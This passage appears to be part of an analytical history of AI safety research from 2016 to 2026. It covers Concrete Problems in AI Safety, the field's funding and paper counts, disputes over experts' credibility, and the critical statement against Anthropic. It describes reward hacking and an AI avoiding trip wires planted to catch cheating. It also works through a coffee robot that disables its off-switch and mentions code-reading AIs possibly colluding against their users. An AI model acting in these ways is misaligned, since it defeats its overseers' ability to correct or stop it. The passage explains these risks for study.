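| Scalable oversight | Satisfy a person who only glances at the room | The tool AI dispute over whether people can check every plan | Hide the reward in 90% of practice runs |
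| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on learning from mistakes | Build toy worlds with disasters that a careful learner could foresee |
| Distributional shift | Use factory chemicals in an office | The tank network that learned to spot cloudy days | Train a speech recognizer that knows when noise has made it unreliable |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" itself linked some of its problems to older worries about AI. It cited earlier work on "low impact" agents and described reward hacking as a generalization of wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward. Two of its other problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, already had large literatures in machine learning. The paper therefore put some old worries into new terms and grouped them with problems that engineers already had.

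**Side effects** show how the translation worked. Suppose that a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps and breaks a vase, and a detour takes six. The robot scores 6 by the direct route and 4 by the detour, so it breaks the vase. The designer can list vases as forbidden, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Amodei and colleagues discussed penalizing change in general:

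score = task reward − penalty × amount of change.

With a penalty of 3 for each thing changed, the direct route scores 3 and the detour still scores 4. (The box moves too, but by the same amount on both routes.) Now suppose someone in the room is about to drink a cup of coffee. If the program measures change from how the room looked at the start, the robot loses 3 points if the cup is emptied, and it can avoid that penalty by stopping the person from drinking. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The person would have drunk the coffee anyway, so the robot loses points by interfering. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already holding something heavy.

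In 2012 Yudkowsky had told Karnofsky that a program can report the important side effects of a plan only if it has a model of what people care about. The penalty was an attempt to avoid this requirement, since a machine that changes very little has less need to know which changes matter. It only partly succeeds, because the designer still has to choose how to measure change. Depending on that choice, a spinning fan may count as a constant part of the room or as a continual change.

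Reward hacking made the smiley argument relevant to existing systems. Hibbard had insisted in 2006 that a recognizer built in an age of superintelligence would not be fooled. By 2016 researchers had made images that fooled neural networks, and Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a learned reward could have the same weakness. They also described an evolutionary program that was set to design a circuit to keep time and produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Such cases show that a system can meet a literal goal in a way its designers never imagined, though they don't prove that a superintelligence would make smileys.

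**Scalable oversight** deals with the limits of human attention. A person could judge the robot well by inspecting the office for hours, but nobody can do that for every practice run. The proposed remedy was to combine a few careful inspections with many easily collected signals, and have the program learn when those signals are reliable. A robot that hides dirt under the rug, for example, would pass a glance but fail an inspection. The problem resembles Yudkowsky's old objection about speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", but a researcher could now test a remedy on Atari games.

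**Distributional shift** means that a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on. Suppose that 90% of a speech recognizer's training recordings are clean and 10% are noisy, and that it gets 2% of the words wrong in clean speech and 30% in noisy speech. Its average error in training is 4.8%. If half the speech it meets in use is noisy, the average is 16%. A programmer who knows both mixtures can predict this by giving each training example the weight

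weight = frequency in use / frequency in training.

Each noisy recording gets a weight of 5 and each clean one about 0.56, and the weighted average error is 16%. The method assumes that the right answer for a given recording stays the same. It fails if the training data contained no noisy recordings, because the formula then divides by zero. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint in 2013, when he said that no test would have covered a superintelligence's situation.

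### What the translation left out

Amodei and colleagues left out the intelligence explosion and the question of how fast a machine might improve, as well as decision theory and proofs about programs that rewrite themselves. They said MIRI worked at "a more philosophical level" and had not focused much on modern machine learning. Bostrom's treacherous turn appears only in a warning that a sufficiently capable program might recognize and avoid trip wires, which are weaknesses planted to reveal cheating.

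They mentioned the problem of switching a machine off only in passing, but researchers at DeepMind soon took it up. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these problems into small games on a grid, and added one that tested whether people can interrupt a program safely. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the reward they received, but failed the games in which that reward left out something the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with the omission.

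A machine learning researcher could now work on safety without agreeing with Bostrom or trusting Yudkowsky. This was useful, but it did not settle the disputed premises. We learn little about a machine that can outwit its operators by getting a robot to avoid vases, and the robot's failures don't show that anyone will build such a machine.

The choice of problems also affected who counted as an expert. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) credits *Concrete Problems* with helping to set the field's early technical agenda, and argues that a field's boundaries determine which researchers get invited into public and political discussions. It counts any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues had praised work on bias and privacy but listed these subjects as related topics.

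### University posts, company teams and training

Two months after the paper appeared, Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell. The staff hoped the centre would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. They knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on these risks than Russell, and they noted his good reputation throughout the field. They forecast a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. In 2021 they renewed the grant at $11,955,246 over five years, partly to train more students (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

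The Future of Life Institute held another meeting in 2017, at Asilomar in California. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) remembered three groups there: people from technology companies, academic AI researchers like himself, and futurists. A woman sat down beside him and began by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. He thought, "Whoa, at least buy me a drink first!" He wrote that the academics disliked such speculation because the AI winters had taught them to value rigorous results over predictions.

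In October 2026 Conitzer attended a workshop run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where his group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors. He found he could no longer sort people so easily into groups. Academics were still a little more cautious, but AI could already do so much that they no longer needed to speculate. This is one man's memory of two events, but he attended both as an academic and has no obvious reason to flatter the futurists.

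Companies supplied many of the jobs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how DeepMind gave people interested in alignment (making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want) more money and research time than a university could. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said he was "relatively well-insulated" from its commercial side. From about 2022 the companies restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described layers of policy, legal and communications staff who mostly commented on how a paper would look. Whether safety researchers in companies serve their employers' interests became a separate dispute.

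Others joined nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, often after a training programme. The best known, MATS, pairs beginners with established researchers. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and it became nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. In 2005, nobody assessed newcomers, who could learn the subject only from essays and mailing lists.

### Counting the papers

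The newest measure of the field's size comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro collected 69,344 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. They counted 2,182 as safety papers, none of which named Black communities.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
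| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. In a second pass, it removed papers that treated safety as a side issue. A different model made the same decision in 85% of the second-pass cases, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. One author then checked the cases where the two models differed.

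Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly. Another team had classified many of the same papers, and the pair's first pass counted only 27% of that team's safety papers as safety research. Most of the rest concerned the reliability of ordinary systems or had nothing to do with safety by the narrower standard. A broader definition therefore gives a much larger field. The count also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where much of this research appears.

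Agent foundations, the mathematical work that MIRI had favoured, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. This looks like a collapse, but the number of papers hardly changed:

2020: 17.6% of 34 ≈ 6 papers

2025: 0.6% of 1,282 ≈ 8 papers.

The rest of the field grew from about 28 papers to about 1,274. Silva and Oduro call the shares from years with so few papers unstable, and reclassifying two papers would have moved the 2020 figure by six percentage points. Levinstein and Soares's 2020 paper would not have counted either, because a philosophy journal published it. The series also starts four years after *Concrete Problems*, so it doesn't cover the period when researchers first adopted the new vocabulary.

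Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers: working out what happens inside a model, attacking models to find their weaknesses, and training them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers mainly concern deceptive AI, ways of controlling an untrustworthy system, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. These are the subjects people usually mention to explain why the field matters. The low count is partly due to the choice of conferences, since companies often publish tests for dangerous abilities in their own reports.

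### Did the credibility disputes cause the change?

Research on AI risk changed in form around 2015 and 2016, and most of its growth came years later. The shift and the later growth may have had different causes.

There is fairly direct evidence that credibility affected the form the field took. Musk said he was giving because leading researchers had spoken up. Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly for his standing, and included the centre's future reputation in its forecast. Amodei and colleagues cited critics' complaints about imprecise speculation as a reason for avoiding extreme scenarios. But most of them were already machine learning researchers, and people usually prefer problems that suit their skills. Early drafts and letters might show whether they cut passages on superintelligence for fear of ridicule or had never found the subject useful. Evidence of such cuts would make the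 credibility explanation much stronger.

Progress in deep learning explains the growth better. About 85% of the safety papers from 2020 to 2025 appeared in the last two years, after millions of people had begun using chatbots. Researchers now had capable systems to attack, inspect and retrain. This also fits Conitzer's view that the academics became less wary because of what AI could do. But better AI can't be the whole cause, because researchers in AI ethics had the same chatbots to study and their share of accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Safety research may have suited the new systems better or had richer backers.

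Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Russell would probably not have announced his centre without a large grant. But the effect of money is hard to separate from that of credibility when funders choose people for their reputations. One possible test would be to compare the later careers of applicants who narrowly won grants in 2015 with those of applicants who narrowly lost. If the losers went on to work on safety just as often, the money made little difference to who entered the field.

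Russell's standing as a respected researcher helped the subject, but this doesn't mean that attacks on Yudkowsky's lack of a degree brought Russell into it. A historian would need to know when Russell and others became worried, and whether they had followed the disputes over credentials. It would also help to know whether their students and close colleagues took up the subject sooner than similar researchers elsewhere.

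If a lack of credentials had been holding agent foundations back, the topic should have grown once academics published work on it in good journals. If the main obstacle was that nobody could run experiments on it, it should have stayed small while experimental topics grew. The count fits the second prediction better, but the comparison is rough. Six and eight papers are weak evidence, and funders' preferences could have produced the same result.

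Despite Yudkowsky's poor credentials, many of the field's leading researchers say his writing helped persuade them to join it, according to Transformer. Russell's involvement did not quickly win over other academics. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". On this evidence, arguments about credibility probably had a large effect on the field's early vocabulary and on who received its first big grants, but only a small effect on its eventual size.

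### A field with its own institutions

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a study of how people in the field build a community and decide what counts as knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human existence had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". In their account, recruitment and research strengthen each other. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a club, get career advice from people who share its concerns, join a company, and then read and discuss papers on the same forums. Members also work in companies, universities and policy organizations, so their ideas spread far beyond the forums.

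The study describes one route into the field convincingly. But researchers who start from forums and career advice will mostly find people who use them, and may miss engineers who took up safety because an employer assigned it. The way a community forms also doesn't settle whether its claims are true, since physicists too recruit students who already find physics interesting. The study is better evidence on Goldman's point that agreement counts for less when people have learned their views from the same sources.

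Transformer's article makes the sharper charge that the field built a "parallel universe" in place of academic institutions. Researchers can find training, money and readers without leaving it. Friends and partners work for one another's funders. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the internal workings of models ignore earlier work and rediscover known methods. Other researchers compared studies of scheming AI with the ape language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see.

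Researchers offered several replies. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also poor, and some reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Many people believe they need to work inside a company to study the best models, although access varies even there. Krueger had heard less impressive reasons from colleagues outside universities, including that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers.

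The replies about speed and bad reviewing justify publishing early, but not going without outside criticism, which can also be fast. The charge is also too broad, because 97% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count appeared at mainstream conferences. It is stronger against the forums, which developed their own credential. To join the Alignment Forum, a person must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough.

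### Research norms and an invitation to mathematicians

Keivan Navaie, an engineer at Lancaster University, wants stricter rules for safety research than for the rest of AI. In most of AI, researchers try to show that a system can do something. In safety they often have to show that it won't do something, which takes far more evidence. Suppose that a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because

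(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 5%,

so a system that bad would pass all the tests about one time in twenty. Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system doesn't behave better when someone is testing it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles. Under these, researchers would publish their plans in advance, report their failures, and keep a list of what remains uncertain. They would commission at least one independent team to try to break the result behind any major safety claim. They could withhold dangerous details, but would have to list what they withheld and explain why. This would partly solve an old problem with the Singularity Institute, whose donors could not tell whether it was keeping good work secret or had none.

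Navaie tried out some of his measures on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. He coded all ten himself, and given the statistical margin, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. He had no comparison group, and independent replication is uncommon across AI research, so the pilot doesn't show that safety researchers do worse than other AI researchers. His rules would take time to follow, and a team that adopted them alone would fall behind its rivals. He therefore looks to institutions such as conferences and funders to get everyone to adopt them together.

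The mathematician Lionel Levine has tried to bring in people trained in mathematics. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) sorts open problems by branch of mathematics, so that specialists can start with their own. Several come from agent foundations, including one about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Levine asks what happens if the players are programs that can read each other's code.

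A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would then betray an equally cooperative program that someone had formatted differently. Six authors, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, studied a better program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each has to prove something about the other, which is trying to prove something about the first. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb gets them out. Write □φ for "φ has a proof". Löb showed that

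if a system can prove (□φ → φ), then it can prove φ.

Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If φ has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove φ, and both FairBots therefore cooperate. If arithmetic proves only true statements about the programs, no opponent can exploit a FairBot by betraying it.

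This FairBot may search forever for a proof. The mathematician Andrew Critch found a version that only checks proofs up to a fixed length, and Levine asks how high that limit must be for two copies to cooperate. Levine also warns that AI systems that can read one another's code might cooperate against the people they work for. The theorem applies when programs can prove things about each other's behaviour. Levine describes current AI as largely illegible even to the engineers who design it, so two of today's systems could not use FairBot's method as it stands.

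## 2021 to 2026: leading AI scientists join in, and the accusations change

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning that AI might wipe out humanity. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for the work on neural networks behind modern AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Hinton left mainly to criticize Google freely. But Hinton said he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

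Hinton gave technical reasons for his change of mind. The brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models then had perhaps one trillion, yet such a model stored far more facts than any person knows. He suspected that the models had a better way of learning than the brain does. Thousands of copies of a model can also be trained on different texts and pool what they learn by combining the changes to their connections, while people have to explain things to each other in sentences. The point about copies is hard to dispute. The comparison of connections is weaker, because the models were trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes and may have learned less from each page.

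The same month, Bengio published an argument that a computer could in principle match the brain, because the brain is a biological machine. He argued that a computer that learned as well as a person would then overtake people, because it could read faster and share what it learned with its copies. It would be dangerous if its goals conflicted with human ones, and one careless or malicious person could be enough to create such a system. Chalmers had used similar premises in 2010, but unlike Bengio, he had never built a neural network that other researchers relied on.

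On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists three other Anthropic leaders among the signers, including Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*. The statement gave no probability, mechanism or policy, so a signature revealed little about what the signer expected. But after this statement and the 2015 lists of worried researchers, critics could hardly say that nobody who understood AI was concerned.

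### Disagreement among equals

LeCun called the fear of an AI takeover preposterous. He could no longer attribute it to people outside the field, but he had a substantive argument, which *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes at length. Like some earlier sceptics, he thought machines would have no drive for power unless engineers built one in. He also answered the usual objection, that a robot sent to fetch coffee would stop anyone from switching it off because it couldn't finish the errand if it were off. He argued that engineers would have to be extremely talented to build that robot and extremely stupid to leave out the obvious safeguards.

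Suppose the robot earns 1 point for delivering the coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Disabling the switch takes time, which reduces its score by 0.02 points.

leave the switch alone: 0.90

disable the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

The robot disables the switch without any instinct for survival, so LeCun was wrong if he meant that engineers would have to program such behaviour. But he was right about the obvious case, because if engineers subtract 0.5 points for touching the switch, disabling it scores only 0.48 and the robot leaves it alone. The robot might still lock the kitchen door, which nobody thought to penalize. The real disagreement is whether engineers can cover the cases they haven't thought of. Yampolskiy replied that research shows such drives can arise for economic reasons, but this doesn't address the safeguards.

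Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave a different reason in 2024, telling *El País* that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Hibbard had drawn much the same inference in 2006, and the answer to both is that a machine can understand what people value without being motivated by it.

An outsider who can't settle these arguments may want to count the experts. There is a constraint on how to do this fairly. Either an expert warns or the expert doesn't, so

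if P(warns | danger) > P(warns | no danger), then P(doesn't warn | danger) < P(doesn't warn | no danger).

Anyone who treats Hinton's warning as evidence of danger must therefore treat LeCun's dismissal as evidence against it, unless something else distinguishes them, such as how carefully each has studied the question. Suppose that a leading researcher would warn 60% of the time if the danger were serious and 30% of the time if it weren't. Two warnings and one dismissal multiply the odds of serious danger by

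(0.6 / 0.3)² × (0.4 / 0.7) ≈ 2.3.

That is a modest change. The three men had also influenced each other for decades, so their opinions deserve less weight than three independent opinions would.

### Hype, money and ideology

Other critics questioned the motives behind these warnings. Timnit Gebru, who studies bias in AI, had lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she saw talk of extinction as a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies, and she challenged the credibility of those who had switched from praising AI to warning about it. In October 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would help their own companies. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later traced the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies, including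 transhumanism and effective altruism, that they connected with eugenics.

Yampolskiy had made the opposite charge in 2021. He compared AI developers to tobacco companies that denied the dangers of smoking, and quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that a man's salary can prevent him from understanding something. In one theory, companies hide the danger to avoid regulation, and in the other they advertise it to attract investment and shape regulation. Both may be true of different companies, or of one company at different times. But since self-interest could lead a company either to deny the danger or to advertise it, pointing to that motive gives little reason to believe or disbelieve what the company says.

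Swoboda and colleagues set out the claim about diversion as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies' and politicians' attention towards the future. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does now. They grant that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that warnings caused the growth. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check this reasoning without trusting him.

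Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms, in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The result applies only to public concern. Warnings could still crowd out other work by legislators and funders, who have limited time and money. Even that would be a reason to change priorities and wouldn't show that extinction is impossible.

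### Two groups of experts

Critics such as Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention to return to known problems, including misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy. This implied relying on different experts, those who study present harms. They have cases and measurements, and they know how companies behave when a safeguard costs money. That knowledge is relevant to whether anyone will use the safeguards LeCun took for granted, but it is less useful for judging what a much more capable machine could do.

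AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and kept 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper, and reported that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Their figures imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between one of each. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, about half would have been within one field.

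The separation is real, but some of the other evidence for it is weaker than the abstract suggests. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take to mean that the connection depends on a few people. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from how researchers in general write papers together. The classification also relied on keywords, and about half of the authors in the network had used words from both lists. The study did not compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring subjects, which might be just as separate.

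Differences in method may explain some of the distance between safety and ethics researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 of them and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to place less value on research with human subjects and to collaborate less across disciplines. Most of the sample came through a conference meant to unite the two fields, so researchers who avoid such meetings may be further apart. The survey and interviews don't show which group is right about extinction, but Goldman's warning about counting the experts on each side applies to both.

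### The "wrong experts"

Proponents had also begun to argue from credentials. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in 2021 that most AI researchers were the "wrong experts", because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. An expert on cement, he wrote, isn't necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits. He also wanted readers to discount public intellectuals with no formal training in the subject. Yet when critics objected that many safety researchers don't write code, he answered that a person can understand the danger of biological weapons without working in a laboratory.

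In their longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) called the demand for coding experience gatekeeping. In the introduction, they promised to "implicitly reveal the motivations" of the critics. Later they wrote that they couldn't in good faith say whether any sceptic had a hidden motive, and invited readers to look into the question on both sides.

The two positions on expertise are consistent if Yampolskiy meant that building AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging its risks. Fire inspection is likewise a different skill from construction, but fire inspectors have records of real fires, whereas Yampolskiy conceded that nobody could test a superintelligence because none existed. Most of the people he regarded as the right experts had entered the field because they already believed in the risk, so their consensus is partly a result of who joined.

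He was less consistent about counting opinions. He cited open letters signed by thousands of leading practitioners as evidence of a broad consensus, but when sceptics cited the majority of AI researchers, he answered that nobody gets to vote on reality. He also wrote that a sharp mind would find it difficult to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. That makes a critic's disagreement a sign of ignorance or dullness, and readers had the same problem with Yudkowsky's ranking of AI scientists in 2008. If AI researchers are the wrong experts, Hinton's and Bengio's careers also add little to their warnings.

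### Reviews of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book under this title in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody chooses what goals it ends up with. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who like sweetness so much that they invented calorie-free sweeteners. They also argue that engineers can practise only on machines too weak to defeat humanity, but their methods have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. The publisher promoted the book with praise from the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, who are eminent in fields other than AI.

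William MacAskill, the philosopher who had criticized functional decision theory in 2019, mostly addressed Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in his review. He thought their comparison of AI training with evolution was weak, because engineers can choose the training examples, test a system in many situations and try again. He also thought they moved too quickly from the claim that an AI's goals will be imperfect to the claim that those goals will be catastrophic. His complaint that they had not revised their views enough was a criticism of them personally, but readers can check it against their earlier writing.

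Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, argued that the book's case depends on a sudden jump in ability, which it does little to defend. If each system is only slightly stronger than the last, engineers can learn from each one's failures. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered that no sudden jump is needed, because even with gradual progress, people will at some point depend on an AI that could defeat them. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a version of this disagreement in 2008. Harms is right that a first time must come, but Collier's objection still matters because the pace of progress affects how well prepared people would be for it.

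In *The Atlantic*, the science writer Adam Becker combined the two kinds of criticism. He complained that the authors had not made a scientific case based on evidence, which is a criticism of their argument. The headline called them "useful idiots", implying that people who describe AI as godlike help the companies selling it. That may fairly describe the book's effect on the market, but it would be just as fair if the authors were right about extinction.

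### A statement against a safety-minded company

By 2026 some of the sharpest accusations were about conduct. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, presented itself as an AI company devoted to safety. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the statement had more than 1,000 signers within a week, and that Anthropic had raised over $81 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering.

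The signers had little else in common. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner; the psychologist Steven Pinker, who in 2018 had ridiculed scenarios of AI takeover; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Soares and Yampolskiy signed alongside Torres, a fierce critic of the movement they belong to. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls them a "rare coalition". They could all accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy whether or not they believed its warning. If self-improving AI is as dangerous as Anthropic claims, racing to build it looks reckless, and if it isn't, the company is frightening people to sell a product.

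Pearl's prize and Pinker's professorship don't make either man an authority on Anthropic's conduct. Anyone with the documents can check most of the charges that Constantin (2026) sets out in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

| Charge | How to check it |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage | Read the share prospectus |
| In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause on its own | Compare the old and new safety policies |
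| It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills | Compare its proposals with the bills |
| It seeks power "in the name of the greater good" | No document can settle this |

The charge about lobbying is complicated. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) examined Anthropic's leaked draft bill and found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also credited Anthropic with taking bold positions at substantial cost, but thought a company could be the best available and still not be good enough.

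One defence against the charge of hypocrisy is that if other companies will build the technology anyway, a person who fears it might reasonably want a careful company to be in front. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, posting as So8res (2026), took this defence seriously and said he had no confident view of what was right in such circumstances. But he argued that anyone who takes on the job must do everything possible to change the circumstances, and judged that Anthropic's leaders had not. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause costs a company money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than another warning, although its value depends on how long it lasts and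 what Anthropic does during it.

### When a motive is evidence

A speaker's motives matter most when the listener can't check what the speaker says. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and someone reports on it from tests nobody else can see. An independent tester calls 95% of safe systems and 10% of dangerous ones safe. A company that wants to sell the system calls 99% of safe systems and 70% of dangerous ones safe.

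| Who reports | Chance it is safe, after "safe" | Chance it is dangerous, after "dangerous" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent tester | 90% | 95% |
| Company selling the system | 59% | 97% |

The company's reassurance is worth little, but its admission of danger is worth slightly more than the tester's, because it would hardly ever say such a thing about a safe system. People who found the 2023 statement persuasive often reasoned this way about the heads of laboratories. Gebru's objection amounts to changing one number. If warnings attract investors, a company might call 25% of safe systems dangerous, and its warning would then raise the chance of danger only to

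0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25) ≈ 55%.

Her attack on motives is therefore relevant to the executives' signatures, but it has less force against Hinton, who had left Google, or Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". People who resign may also want attention, but they usually give up pay and influence.

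Motives matter much less when the listener can check the argument. LeCun worked for Meta when he dismissed the danger, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic in the coffee robot example. Some signers of the 2026 statement had founded other AI companies and might benefit from Anthropic's embarrassment, but readers can compare the two versions of Anthropic's safety policy for themselves.

Many cases lie between the two. When a company publishes a report on the safety of its own model, outsiders can check the reasoning but may not be able to tell whether the report left out a test that went badly. The company's financial interest doesn't justify rejecting valid reasoning, but it is a good reason to ask for someone independent to see all the tests.

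## How well credentials predicted who was right

Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence. By late 2026, enough predictions about AI could be checked to compare how well people with and without credentials in the field had forecast its progress.

### A spreadsheet error

A well-known early test seemed to show that credentials had not predicted who was right. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, which two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of these as coming from experts and 33 from non-experts. About 34% of the experts' predictions and 39% of the non-experts' placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed followed much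 the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody was an expert on when AI would arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected this result. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts the date of human-level AI may wait decades to find out. Armstrong and Sotala added that people can forecast steady work fairly well but not sudden insight, such as that needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

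They also tested a popular attack on experts' motives, the claim that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data did not support this claim.

Four years later, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. The public spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached the prediction, but not whether the person was an expert. In the column for method, 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the person relied on expert intuition and gave no further reasons. Because the comparison used this column to separate experts from non-experts, Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good and three others appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

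AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* divides the predictors into four groups by their work. A clean-up removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions. Armstrong recounted the predictions for the same four groups. The table takes its dates from the cleaned data and its percentages from Armstrong's recount, so the groups do not match exactly.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date for human-level AI | Predicted it 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted it more than 75 years ahead |
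| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
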